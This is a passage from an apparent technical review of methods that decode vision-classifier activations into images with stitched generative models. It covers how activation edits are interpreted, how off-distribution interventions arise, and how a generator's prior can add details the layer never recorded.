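The networks differ in how strongly their activations react to errors in the pictures. When Perera and colleagues rebuilt FeatInv for five networks, they also measured the perceptual distance LPIPS. Swin, the predecessor of SwinV2, had the pictures closest to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.301, but by far the lowest cosine similarity, at 0.346. ConvNeXt's pictures were further from the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.346, but had a cosine similarity of 0.927. Swin's activations evidently change a lot in response to errors that barely affect ConvNeXt's.

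A single figure from this comparison means little on its own, since Neukirch and colleagues had reported 0.61 for ConvNeXt with the same method. Perera and colleagues used larger images, a newer Stable Diffusion and their own training set, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

Grid size is another likely cause. ResNet50 takes images 224 pixels wide, and SwinV2 takes images 384 pixels wide. Both shrink the width by a factor of 32, which leaves 49 positions in ResNet50's map and 144 in SwinV2's. With about three times as many positions, the stitch gets much more precise information about where things were in the image. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, which ranks encoders by how well a trained decoder can rebuild images from their features, reports consistent gains from higher spatial resolution. Resolution is partly a property of the source network, but people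 usually mean something else when they say that one network represents images better than another.

The design of the stitch can matter as much as the choice of network. Neukirch and colleagues also tried feeding SwinV2's map into the ControlNet through cross-attention instead of bilinear enlargement. Cross-attention lets every output position draw on every input position, so nothing in the design ties a part of the map to the same part of the picture. Changing only the stitch in this way lowered the similarity from 0.57 to 0.37 and raised FID from 11.56 to 22.72. The drop in similarity is about as large as the gap between ResNet50 and ConvNeXt.

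Some of the gap may still come from the representations. ResNet50B has the same architecture as ResNet50, and its similarity is higher by 0.10, though its FID is worse. But the table doesn't show whether its representation is richer or easier to fit. It would help to pass each photograph through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder alone, and then through the source network, to find the highest similarity that any stitch could reach. Scoring all the reconstructions in the same test network would also make their scores comparable.

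Neukirch and colleagues also ran pictures from a collection of artworks through the ConvNeXt stitch. The reconstructions kept the content well, but their style differed from the originals more than it did for photographs. Either ConvNeXt represents artistic style weakly, or the stitch, which was trained on photographs, never learned to pass style on to the diffusion model.

### A diffusion model trained on one representation

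In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) freeze only the source network and train an entire diffusion model to generate images from its representation. They call the result a Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM). Each representation needs its own RCDM. RCDM doesn't use a pre-trained generator, so it isn't a stitch. It belongs with Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders, except that it can produce many images for one activation.

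In RCDM, the source representation is usually the pooled vector of a ResNet50, which has 2,048 numbers. A fully connected layer reduces it to 512 numbers, which control the normalisation layers in every block of the denoiser. Each of these layers brings every channel to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies it by one number and adds another, both computed from the representation. The two numbers are the same at every position in a channel, which suits a vector without a spatial layout.

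Bordes and colleagues use RCDM to study self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. The methods they chose train a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of one image, such as different crops or a greyscale version. During training, a small extra network called the projector takes the output of the main network, the backbone, as its input, and the similarity requirement applies to the projector's output. People usually discard the projector after training because the backbone's representation works better for other tasks. In Bordes and colleagues' tests, a linear classifier reached 69.1% to 74.8% accuracy on ImageNet using the backbone's representation and 61.2% to 64.9% using the projector's, depending on the training method.

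The pictures suggest a reason. Samples generated from the same backbone representation barely varied, even in the animal's pose and size, while samples generated from the projector's output varied much more.

Bordes and colleagues then altered the input image and checked whether the samples changed with it. Samples from the backbone reflected changes in the object's scale, in the background's colours and between colour and greyscale, although training had pushed the network to ignore such differences. They did not reflect vertical shifts. Samples from the projector still reflected scale, but not greyscale or background colour. The researchers conclude that the projector produces most of the invariance and the backbone keeps the information.

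Each representation had its own RCDM, and the projector's may have trained less well, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the linear classifiers show the same loss of information without any generator. The direction of the result is also expected, since the projector computes its output from the backbone's and can't add information about the image. If a generated picture correctly changes to greyscale when the input does, that is strong evidence that the representation encodes the change, because the diffusion model has no other source of information about the input.

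Samples from a network trained on labels varied more than those from the self-supervised backbones, particularly in background and object style. Bordes and colleagues also followed Rombach and colleagues' procedure to attack each network with small changes to a photograph of a dog. The label-trained network's samples turned into lions, while those from the self-supervised backbones remained dogs until the changes were visible to people.

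### Finding the original among 50,000 images

Bordes and colleagues test faithfulness by running the source network on each generated picture and ranking ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by how close their representations are to the picture's. They record the rank of the image that supplied the original representation. A rank of 1 means no other validation image is closer. They report the mean rank and the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank. For ranks of 1, 1 and 4, the mean rank is 2 and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 0.75.

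| Training method of the source network | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINO (self-supervised) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins (self-supervised) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV (self-supervised) | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Labels | 5.65 | 0.69 |

Ranks are easier to compare between networks than cosine similarities because they don't depend on how far apart a network's activations usually lie, but they do depend on how many other images have activations close to the original's. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and training on labels pulls images of the same class together. The same small error can therefore put several other images ahead of the original in the label-trained network and none in a self-supervised one. So the label-trained network's rank of 5.65 doesn't necessarily mean that RCDM fits it worse.

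The test is also easier to pass when few other images resemble the original. A picture only has to be closer to its own original than to 49,999 other photographs, most of which show something completely different. Still, RCDM achieves these near-perfect ranks with pooled vectors, while FeatInv's similarity dropped to between 0.09 and 0.18 with the same kind of input. The two tests use different source networks and measures, but RCDM's results suggest that pooling alone doesn't explain FeatInv's low scores.

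*Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) also trains its generator around one frozen encoder, but in stages. A flow model first produces the encoder's deepest features and then reverses the encoder one segment at a time. Its intermediate outputs are therefore activations of the encoder's layers, though the method is meant to generate images, not to interpret the encoder.

### How much of the generator to train

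At the opposite extreme, *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) uses a frozen Stable Diffusion without training anything. It steers sampling to reduce the squared distance between the picture's features and the target features. With ResNet50 and an image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, most of the generated images showed the main content recognisably. The method has no stitch that could add content. But it needs gradients from the source network for every picture, and like the pixel search, it optimises the quantity used to measure its faithfulness.

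Perera and colleagues fine-tune the whole of Stable Diffusion 2.1 together with its new inputs. Their conditioning layers change a hidden grid u into

u′ = u + g ⊙ u + β,

where a small network computes the grids g and β from the activation, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Unlike RCDM's layers, these can do something different at every position. They start at zero, as in ControlNet. The model also begins from a rough estimate of the latent code plus noise, instead of from pure noise. These are the results for ConvNeXt, together with those of the rebuilt FeatInv:

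| Measure | FeatInv, rebuilt | Perera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy (decibels, higher is better) | 15.17 | 20.78 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.346 | 0.171 |
| FID (lower is better) | 8.74 | 4.19 |
| Cosine distance in ConvNeXt (lower is better) | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| MUSIQ (higher is better) | 71.94 | 68.27 |

MUSIQ rates how good a picture looks without comparing it to an original. FeatInv scored best on all five networks, but its pictures were much less like the photographs. Someone judging by eye, without the originals, might well have picked the less accurate method.

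Perera and colleagues ran two further experiments that suggest where the improvement comes from. Replacing their conditioning layers with a ControlNet raised LPIPS only from 0.171 to 0.179, and keeping the layers but starting from pure noise raised it to 0.197. Both scores are still far below 0.346. If the rebuilt FeatInv keeps its generator frozen, as the original does, fine-tuning the generator probably accounts for most of the difference. However, fine-tuning makes the generator prior depend on the source network's activations and the training photographs, and a second source network would need a second copy of the generator.

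A frozen generator with a large stitch can nevertheless pass on things that were missing from the stitch's training images. In *The Domain Is a Residue*, Deixelberger and Steinberger (2026) attach a ControlNet to Sana-Sprint, a fast text-to-image model, and give it feature maps from DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. In their account, many images share one map, which fixes what is in the scene and leaves much of its appearance to the generator. They trained this decoder on clear daytime pictures, then decoded maps of foggy, snowy and rainy streets. A classifier trained to recognise clear weather accepted 0%, 0% and 2% of the results, respectively. The generator's prior had therefore not removed the weather, even though they find that weather, lighting and rendering style account for only a small part of the feature map.

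A good picture from FeatInv is not evidence that ResNet50 and Stable Diffusion encode images in similar ways. FeatInv's stitch is a ControlNet with hundreds of millions of weights rather than one convolution, and it may have learned the whole translation itself. Bansal and colleagues kept their stitch simple to avoid this problem.

The ControlNet may also have learned facts about photographs. If pictures of zebras in its training set usually have dry grass at the bottom, it can add dry grass whenever the activation indicates a zebra. The generator could do the same, and one can't tell from the picture which of them added the grass. A linear stitch can pick up such correlations too, but only as weighted sums of the channels at each position. One can also compute exactly which directions of the activation a linear stitch ignores, whereas with a ControlNet one has to test this case by case.

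However, a weak stitch can hide information that the layer encodes, as with the missing tiger face at Layer4. The larger stitch is better for finding out whether a layer encodes something at all, provided that changing the input changes the picture accordingly, as in Bordes and colleagues' greyscale test.

A small stitch into a diffusion model may also be possible. *Scaffold Then Internalize* (2026) uses a light projection layer to bring an encoder's representations into a diffusion transformer, a denoiser built from attention layers. Attention compares positions using "queries" and "keys", then passes on "values" according to how well they match. The method that worked well put the encoder's content into the values only, while the transformer computed the queries and keys from the noisy code. The paper calls this setting impractical for generating new images because it requires the encoder's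 representation of a finished picture. Interpretation starts with that representation, so the requirement is not an obstacle. The experiment used a transformer trained for only 30,000 steps, so it doesn't show that the same method would work with a frozen one. If it did, a linear map from ResNet50's 2,048 channels to a transformer with 1,152 would need about 2.4 million weights instead of 360 million.

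## Changing an activation and decoding the result

A stitch can decode any list of numbers of the right size, including an activation that a researcher has altered. If the researcher raises one unit's value and decodes the activation before and after, the difference between the two pictures gives some idea of what the unit represents. The pictures alone can't show whether the classifier uses that unit in its decision.

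The procedure is much the same for every stitch:

1. Compute the activation z of an image and decode it.
2. Add a change δ and decode z + δ with the same random numbers.
3. Compare the two pictures.

Comparing the pictures decoded before and after an edit requires using the same random numbers for both, because otherwise the pictures could differ even without an edit. In Rombach and colleagues' stitch, this means keeping the residual v the same. In a diffusion model, it means keeping the same starting noise. Wehrheim and colleagues' regression has no random numbers to match.

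For a linear stitch S(z) = Az + b, the effect on the latent code is simple:

S(z + δ) − S(z) = Aδ.

The original activation cancels out when the old code is subtracted from the new one, so raising unit 7 by 2 moves the code by twice the seventh column of A, whichever image the activation came from.

### Tuning 2,048 units

Wehrheim and colleagues apply this to every unit in ResNet-50's penultimate layer. They start from a generated image and move one unit in small steps from the lowest to the highest value they observed for it, decoding the result at each step. With 2,048 units and 100 images per class, there are too many sequences to inspect by eye, so they measure the changes automatically.

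A small segmentation network marks nine parts of the dog in each picture: nose, snout, eyes, ears, tongue, head, body, legs and tail. It takes StyleGAN-XL's hidden activations as input and needs only five hand-labelled images per class. For each part, the researchers compute the area, the brightness, the entropy (a measure of how uneven the surface looks), and the elongation and angle of a fitted ellipse, for a total of 45 numbers per picture.

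To find out whether a unit affects one part or many, they collect the changes in a vector x with k entries and compute its sparsity:

s(x) = (√k − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1).

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x and ‖x‖₂ is its length. For area alone, k is 9. If only the ears change, the ratio ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂ is 1 and s = (3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1. If the ears change by 4 and the snout by 3, the ratio is 7/5 = 1.4 and s = 0.8. If all nine parts change equally, the ratio is 3 and s = 0. The score doesn't depend on the size of the change, so a unit that barely enlarges the ears and does nothing else also gets 1.

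A few units were highly specific, lengthening the legs, enlarging the eyes or lengthening the ears while the areas of the other parts changed little. Others changed several parts at once, often the snout, ears and head together. In their *Supplementary Material*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube add that the changes in each measure roughly follow a normal distribution across the units, which they take as a sign that several units together encode one feature. The tongue depended on relatively few units, and the head on many.

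Some of the mixing probably comes from anatomy. A dog with a bigger head normally has bigger ears and a bigger snout, so a unit that encoded only head size would still look mixed by this score.

Least-squares regression also can't separate the effects of two units well if they nearly always rise together. It may give one a large weight and the other a small or even opposite one. Tuning either unit alone then produces an image that reflects this arbitrary split. A unit that looks specific is therefore a good candidate for closer study, but its sparsity score depends on a column of A as much as on ResNet-50.

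The same caution applies to units that seem to have a stable meaning across classes. In the experiments with fungi, changing one unit altered the cap's size in three of the four kinds and its colour in the fourth, the stinkhorn. Wehrheim and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 encodes the stinkhorn differently. But for the same increase in the unit, a linear stitch moves the latent code by the same amount for all four fungi. The different effect on stinkhorns must therefore arise in StyleGAN-XL, unless the unit's range was very different for them.

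Wehrheim and colleagues identify the units that matter for a class by feeding each new picture back into ResNet-50 and recording how much the probability of the original class changes. They count a unit as highly relevant if the average change exceeds 0.15. Some units passed this threshold for one dog breed, and a few passed it for several. The unit that passed it for the most breeds affected visible features such as colour and snout length and could change the predicted breed. Unit 1113 had a strong effect on Chihuahuas but not on Weimaraners. For Border Collies, no single unit had much effect. Among the fungi, only unit 1131 passed the threshold, and only for the bolete.

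A threshold on probability partly measures how confident the classifier was to begin with. If there are only two classes and the correct one leads by 1 in class score, its probability is 0.73. A unit that cuts the lead by 1 lowers that probability by 0.23, to 0.50. If the lead is 5, the same unit lowers the probability by only 0.011, from 0.993 to 0.982. Border Collies may look robust simply because ResNet-50 recognises them with a larger lead. Changes in the class scores would be easier to compare between breeds.

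### From a Pug to a Chihuahua

Most decisions depend on many units at once, so Wehrheim and colleagues also search for a change Δr to the whole activation r that turns one class into another. They minimise

L = −o_target(r + Δr) + 0.6 · o_orig(r + Δr) − 10 · cos(f(r), f(r + Δr)),

where o_target and o_orig are the scores of the new and the original class, and f is the stitch. The first two terms push the activation towards the new class and away from the old one. The cosine term keeps the latent code pointing in a similar direction, so that the dog stays recognisably the same animal. The search stops when ResNet-50 assigns the regenerated picture to the new class, or after 2,000 steps.

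As the decoded image changed from a Pug to a Chihuahua, the ears grew steadily larger, while their brightness levelled off after the predicted class changed. From a Border Collie to a Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the point where the predicted class changed. The class probability jumped between pictures that people could hardly tell apart.

One would expect a sharp jump from any classifier of this kind, even though the pictures change gradually the whole way. In ResNet-50 the class scores are weighted sums of r, so the difference between two classes' scores changes at a constant rate along a straight path. If the Chihuahua's score minus the Pug's rises from −10 to +10 and no other class matters, the Chihuahua's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 as the difference goes from −2 to +2, which is a fifth of the path. The reported probabilities come from regenerated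 pictures, so they needn't follow this curve exactly.

Linear class scores also simplify the search itself. Write u_target and u_orig for the weights that ResNet-50's last matrix gives to the two classes. Under plain gradient descent, the first two terms of the loss push Δr in the direction

u_target − 0.6 · u_orig

at every step, whichever dog the search started from. Only the cosine term depends on the image, and it can't restrict changes that the stitch maps to zero. As at least 1,536 of the 2,048 directions are of this kind, part of Δr may well raise the Chihuahua score without any effect on the picture.

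Wehrheim and colleagues start from a random Δr and find that different starting points lead to the same class by different routes. The loss does not remove the initial Δr in directions that the stitch ignores, so some of the variety in the solutions could be left over from the random start rather than reflect different ways to represent a Chihuahua.

It is harder to tell whether ResNet-50 relies on ear size, because the search ends only when the picture passes as a Chihuahua, and StyleGAN-XL's Chihuahuas have large ears. A second experiment in the same supplement could serve as a comparison. The researchers keep the generator's random input, change only the class, and interpolate between the two style codes. This shows which features change simply because the generator moves from one breed to the other. A feature that changes much more in the search than in this interpolation would be better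 evidence of what ResNet-50 relies on.

### Weakening a concept and blending two images

If features are spread over several units, it makes sense to change a group of directions together. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, define a concept as a linear subspace of the channel vectors in a feature map. They cluster channel vectors from many images so that each cluster lies close to one subspace, and then compute its main directions. Every channel vector φ splits into one part per concept and a remainder:

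φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_rest.

FeatInv-Viz, a method that Neukirch and colleagues built on their diffusion stitch, multiplies one of these parts by 0.25 and leaves the others unchanged. It decodes the original and altered maps from the same starting noise and computes the colour difference at every pixel. It repeats this with five seeds and takes the median at each pixel, so that one seed for which the generator happened to redraw that spot has little influence. If the five differences are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40, for example, the median is 3, while the mean would be 10.4.

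For photographs of indigo buntings, a small blue bird, ConvNeXt's feature space was divided into three concepts. Weakening each concept mainly changed a different part of the decoded image: the sky or background for the first, the bird's head and breast for the second, and the branches and leaves for the third. Maps of these changes are much finer than those made the usual way, by enlarging a grid of the concept's strength at each position. But ConvNeXt's last grid is very coarse, so the precise outline of a bird in such a map comes from the stitch and the generator. The maps are therefore better evidence of roughly where a concept is than of its exact edges.

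Neukirch and colleagues also blended the feature maps of two images:

z_α = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂.

With suitable pairs, the result combined the foreground of one image with the background of the other, such as a bird in a landscape. To check each blend, the researchers compared z_α with the activation of the picture it produced. The cosine similarity was highest for the unblended maps and usually lowest near equal weights. They took this as a sign that the average of two feature maps isn't generally a meaningful activation. The low similarity could also come from the stitch, which wasn't trained on blends. Both explanations are compatible with the fact that averaging can shorten vectors. The average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.71, so even the size of a blend may be unusual.

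By contrast, copying one region of a feature map into another changed the picture only near the copied region, which suggests that each position in ConvNeXt's map mostly affects its own part of the image.

### Editing the attributes of a face

Rombach and colleagues make their edits somewhere else, in the autoencoder's latent code. A second invertible network, of the kind that separated digit from colour in their test on coloured digits, splits the code of a face into factors for hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age and smile, plus one for everything else. They trained it on pairs of photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labelled attributes. The two photographs in a pair share one attribute, and the loss pulls their values a and b for that factor together through the term

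(b − 0.9a)² / (1 − 0.9²).

For a = 1, this is about 0.05 if b is also 1, and 19 if b is −1.

Editing a face involves replacing one factor with the same factor from another person, running the invertible network backwards to get a new code, and decoding that code into a picture. FaceNet then processes the edited picture, and the distance between its outputs before and after the edit measures how sensitive it is to the changed attribute. FaceNet was particularly sensitive to glasses and gender.

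FaceNet's activations come from a complete picture here, so nothing artificial enters the network partway through. However, the edits can change more than the intended factor. Changing the gender factor also changed hair length, and making people older gave them thin white hair. Rombach and colleagues see this as a sign that their model has learned realistic relationships. But it complicates measuring sensitivity, because part of FaceNet's response to "gender" may be a response to hair.

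Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, likewise edit the picture instead of the activation. They have a vision-language model list attributes, from broad ones such as "beard" to narrow ones such as "goatee". A text-to-image model adds each attribute to a set of photographs, and they rank the attributes by the classifier's average score for the edited photographs. This directly tests whether the classifier's output depends on a visible attribute, without any stitching, but it can't show which layer or units encode the information.

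### Information that a layer holds and information that the classifier uses

A layer holds a piece of information if someone can recover it from the activation. The classifier uses that information if changing it in the activation would change the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the difference with a tiny network that takes three numbers i, j and k, and whose hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the middle unit. For the input (2, 3, 4), the hidden units are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The first unit encodes i + j perfectly, but setting it to 100 would leave the output at 9.

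Real networks contain a lot of information they don't use. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that a simple decoder could read an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. In a second dataset, it recovered shape and texture from the same layer with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. An untrained network hasn't learned to use any of this information, but a sufficiently good stitch could presumably still produce images with the right colours from it.

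Training doesn't remove the gap between what a layer encodes and what the output uses. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, trained a ten-layer ResNet to recognise 2,000 computer-generated people, whose faces they could vary precisely. Random changes to the shape of a face left the network's accuracy at 100%, while changes to the surface texture lowered it by about 55%. The network recognised even grotesquely distorted faces as long as the texture stayed the same. The layer just before the output still encoded which way a face was turned, through the face's shape, although the output relied on the same features whichever way the face was turned.

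To separate the features that this layer held from those that also showed up in the decision, Xu and colleagues computed the redundancy

Red = MI(S; L) + MI(S; R) − MI(S; R, L),

where MI is mutual information, S is one feature of the face, L is the layer's activation and R is the output. If L and R each contain the same one bit about S, the redundancy is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If L contains one bit and R contains none, it is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Only a subset of the features in the layer had an overlap with the output. The measure shows shared information, though, and they didn't change the activation itself to see whether the output followed. They also looked at only the six strongest components of the layer, which covered 26% to 30% of its variance.

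Researchers who study language models met the same problem earlier. They train small classifiers, called probes, to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a hidden layer, but a probe's success doesn't show that the model needs the property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests this by removing the property from the activation and measuring how much worse the model predicts words. It found that the model did not necessarily need the properties that probes read easily.

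A drop in performance after removing a property doesn't prove that the network used it, because removing anything may do some damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the drop with the one caused by removing the same amount of random information, and checks whether adding the property back restores performance. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes the random control as removing the same number of directions as the real edit, chosen at random.

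FeatInv-Viz could use this control too. If weakening a random subspace of the same size changed the bird's head as much as weakening the "head" concept did, we could learn little about the concept from the map.

### Running the edited activation through the rest of the classifier

Editing an activation is the right kind of experiment for finding out what the classifier uses, provided that one measures the right output. In the notation Φ for the layers up to the cut and Ψ for the rest, the direct effect of an edit is

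Ψ(z + δ) − Ψ(z).

When Wehrheim and colleagues test a unit, they read the probability from the regenerated picture instead, so that the edit passes through the stitch, the generator and the whole classifier:

Ψ(Φ(G(S(z + δ)))).

A unit's effect on the class probability of the decoded picture can differ greatly from its direct effect on the class score. Suppose that a unit has no weight for the Pug class but tends to be active for dogs with short snouts. The regression learns to draw a shorter snout when the unit's activation rises. When ResNet-50 processes the new picture, other units respond to the shorter snout, and the Pug probability goes up. The unit would count as relevant to Pugs, although setting it to zero in the original activation would not change the Pug score.

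The opposite error is possible as well. Take a layer with three units, where the stitch reads units 1 and 2 and the rest of the classifier reads units 2 and 3:

| Unit raised | Picture | Direct effect on the class score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | changes | none |
| 2 | changes | changes |
| 3 | stays the same | changes |

Unit 1 holds visible information that the classifier doesn't use. Unit 3 affects the classifier's decision without changing the picture, so a test that relies on the picture won't detect this effect.

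Neukirch and colleagues report that images reconstructed from the unedited feature map kept the classifier's top label in only 63% of cases for ResNet50, 76% for ConvNeXt and 81% for SwinV2. The last feature map fully determines the label, so passing it straight through the remaining layers would give 100%. The stitch, the generator and the resizing of the pictures therefore cause all of the label changes. If an edit to ResNet50's map appeared to change the label in 40% of regenerated pictures, that would hardly differ from the 37% that change with no edit.

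The cross-model test supports the same conclusion. ResNet50's label stayed the same for 77% of the pictures decoded from SwinV2's feature map, compared with 63% of those decoded from its own. ResNet50's own map must contain at least as much information about its decision as SwinV2's, so decoding must have lost some of that information.

The direct check takes almost no computation. In ResNet-50's penultimate layer, raising unit j by c changes a class's score by exactly c times the weight connecting the unit to that class, which can be read from the trained network. The loss in the counterfactual search already uses the edited activation's scores, so Wehrheim and colleagues could report them next to the probabilities from the pictures.

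For concepts, Vielhaben and colleagues supply the same calculation. If only averaging and a final matrix follow the layer, each concept contributes φₗ · u to the score of a class with weights u, and the contributions add up to the whole score apart from a constant. Take a pooled vector (3, 2) and weights (2, −1), with one concept for each entry. The contributions are 6 and −2, and the score is 4. Cutting the first concept to 25% reduces its contribution to 1.5 and the score to −0.5. (ConvNeXt rescales the pooled vector before its final matrix, so there one should run the actual layers on the edited map.)

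The regenerated picture suggests what the edit means, and the direct effect shows whether the edit matters for the classifier's decision. If the classifier's score on the regenerated picture changes in line with the direct effect, the visible change is probably a fair account of what the classifier responded to.

### Edits outside the natural range

Editing an activation may yield one that no image would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid when changing single units. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Exchanging values this way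 is guaranteed to give a natural activation only if the natural activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Wehrheim and colleagues' sweep keeps each unit between its observed minimum and maximum, but it can still produce unnatural combinations of activations. For example, a unit may normally reach its maximum only when fifty others also change, and the sweep leaves those others unchanged.

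Some departures from natural activations are harmless. If the next step is multiplication by a matrix W and the edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0, the result doesn't change. Other departures can produce the expected output for the wrong reason, as in a small example by Grant and colleagues. A layer with activations h₁ to h₄ feeds three ReLU units, and the network chooses class A if the sum of their outputs is positive. The third unit applies its ReLU to h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never positive for the example's natural activations. The average difference between the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0. The network now chooses class A, but only because of a unit that is inactive for every natural member of class A.

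The direct check would not catch this, because it runs the same layers in which the unusual unit switches on. The danger is small for ResNet-50's penultimate layer, because only a single matrix follows it and that matrix has no dormant units. It is greater for earlier layers, which have many ReLUs after them. Grant and colleagues also show that an unnatural edit that looks harmless in one context can change the decision in another, so a test on a few images may miss it.

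One of their remedies is to move the edited activation to the nearest weighted average of natural activations from the intended class. In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three ReLU units output 0 and the switch to class A disappears. However, this point is the midpoint between the example's two natural class A activations, and the network doesn't assign it to class A. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, and Neukirch and colleagues' blends had the same problem.

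The stitch learned only from natural activations, so it extrapolates when given any other kind, and the generator may still turn its output into a convincing picture. This problem is separate from the classifier's problem with such activations. Neukirch and colleagues found that weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it, and suspect that strengthening produces vectors larger than any in the training data. They say reliable results would require a way to detect feature maps outside the model's scope.

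A simple test of how faithful the picture is to the edited activation is to feed the picture back into the network and compare the resulting activation with the edited one. Wehrheim and colleagues do something similar when they measure how many units a counterfactual change involves. They count only changes that remain after the activation is decoded through the stitch and the generator and the picture is fed back into ResNet-50. The stitch may also cause a poor match, so the test needs the same measurement on the unedited activation as a baseline. If the similarity is 0.9 for the unedited activation and 0.5 for the edited one, the edit has probably moved the activation outside the range where the picture is meaningful.

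Rombach and colleagues' attack experiment uses no artificial activations, because the network itself produced the changed activation from the attacked photograph. Taking the change from a real image is safer than choosing new values by hand when a suitable pair of images exists, but two photographs rarely differ in just one feature.

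## What the generator adds to the picture

Even an activation from a real photograph doesn't determine the whole picture. The generator tends to fill in the rest with what was common in its training data. The picture can therefore show details that the layer never recorded and omit some that it did.

### Sampling from p(x|z)

Suppose that a stitch and its generator work perfectly. The source network always gives the same activation for the same image, so Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

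p(x | z) = p(x) / p(z) if Φ(x) = z, and 0 otherwise.

Here p(x) is how common the image x is, and p(z) is the sum of p(x) over all images with the activation z. The source network determines only which images are possible given z, so how often each one appears depends entirely on p(x).

Dosovitskiy and Brox identified this distribution as their ideal target but found it infeasible to compute, so they used its mean instead. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained a model to sample from the distribution one pixel value at a time. With a frozen generator, p(x) reflects both the generator prior and the photographs used to train the stitch. FeatInv, for example, combines Stable Diffusion, which was trained on many kinds of pictures, with a ControlNet trained only on ImageNet.

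Two photographs almost never have exactly the same activation in a large layer, but no real stitch can make use of every tiny difference. A more realistic version allows a tolerance σ:

p(x | z) ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖Φ(x) − z‖² / 2σ²).

A common image whose activation is slightly off can now beat a rare image that matches exactly.

### A leopard in the snow

Suppose a layer records only whether an animal has spotted fur, and that 95% of spotted animals in the training data stand in savanna and 5% in snow. A photograph of a leopard in snow produces the same activation as a photograph of any other spotted animal, so an ideal stitch usually redraws the leopard in savanna. The probability that ten samples all show savanna is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing snow at least once.

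The mistake is easy to spot if the original shows snow, but 95% of originals show savanna. Overall, a sample's background matches the original's in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases, even though the layer contains no information about backgrounds.

Real layers probably hold a little information about most features of an image. Suppose the activation favours the true background by 4 to 1. For the leopard in snow, the prior odds of 19 to 1 for savanna shrink to 19 to 4, so only 17% of samples show snow. For a leopard in savanna, the odds grow to 76 to 1, and about 1% of samples show snow. Someone who drew ten samples for each image could easily miss this difference and conclude that the layer holds no information about the background.

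### What stays the same across samples

Rombach et al. and Bordes et al. both assume that the representation encodes whatever stays constant across samples and not what varies. In the leopard example, applying this rule to ten samples gives a 60% chance of wrongly concluding that the layer encodes savanna. If every spotted animal in the data stood in savanna, drawing more samples would never reveal the mistake.

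The other half of the rule is more reliable. If a well-fitted stitch produces many different backgrounds from one activation, the activation doesn't determine the background.

Measuring the variation doesn't solve the problem. Perera and colleagues train a network to predict a map of how widely the codes of images with the same features are spread at each position of the latent code. This map helps find the parts of a picture that are mostly guesswork. But if snow counts as 0 and savanna as 1, the variance in the leopard example is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for an even split. The map would therefore mark the background as fairly certain, which is correct given the training data.

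Comparing several decoders does little to show which details came from the representation if the decoders were trained on the same photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each of three descriptors that contain no colour information. The decoders usually added the same colours, which were sometimes wrong.

### Predicting the background and responding to it

A defender of the rule could reply that the layer does carry information about the background, since anyone who knows that the animal is spotted can bet on savanna and win 95% of the time. In the statistical sense this is correct. Nash and colleagues measure what a layer preserves by the mutual information

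I(x; z) = H(x) − H(x | z).

The same formula works for the background alone. Suppose half of all animals are spotted, 95% of spotted animals and 5% of plain ones stand in savanna, and the rest stand in snow. The uncertainty about the background is 1 bit without the activation and 0.29 bits with it, so the activation carries 0.71 bits about the background, even though the layer responds only to fur.

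The reply is right that the layer predicts the background, but the layer can do so without responding to it. If someone moves the leopard from savanna to snow, the activation stays the same, and so does everything the classifier computes from it. That is what matters to a researcher who wants to know whether an unusual background could confuse the classifier.

(Bits are also a poor guide to what people notice. In Nash and colleagues' small classifiers, by far the largest drop in their information estimate came between the first two convolutional layers. The samples became visibly more varied mainly in later layers.)

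### Changing only the background

To separate the two readings, one can replace the savanna in a photograph of a leopard with snow, leave the animal untouched, and draw samples from both images' activations with the same random numbers. If the layer records only fur, the activations are identical and so are the samples. If the background in the samples changes to snow, the layer must have recorded something about the background, because the stitch receives only that layer's activations.

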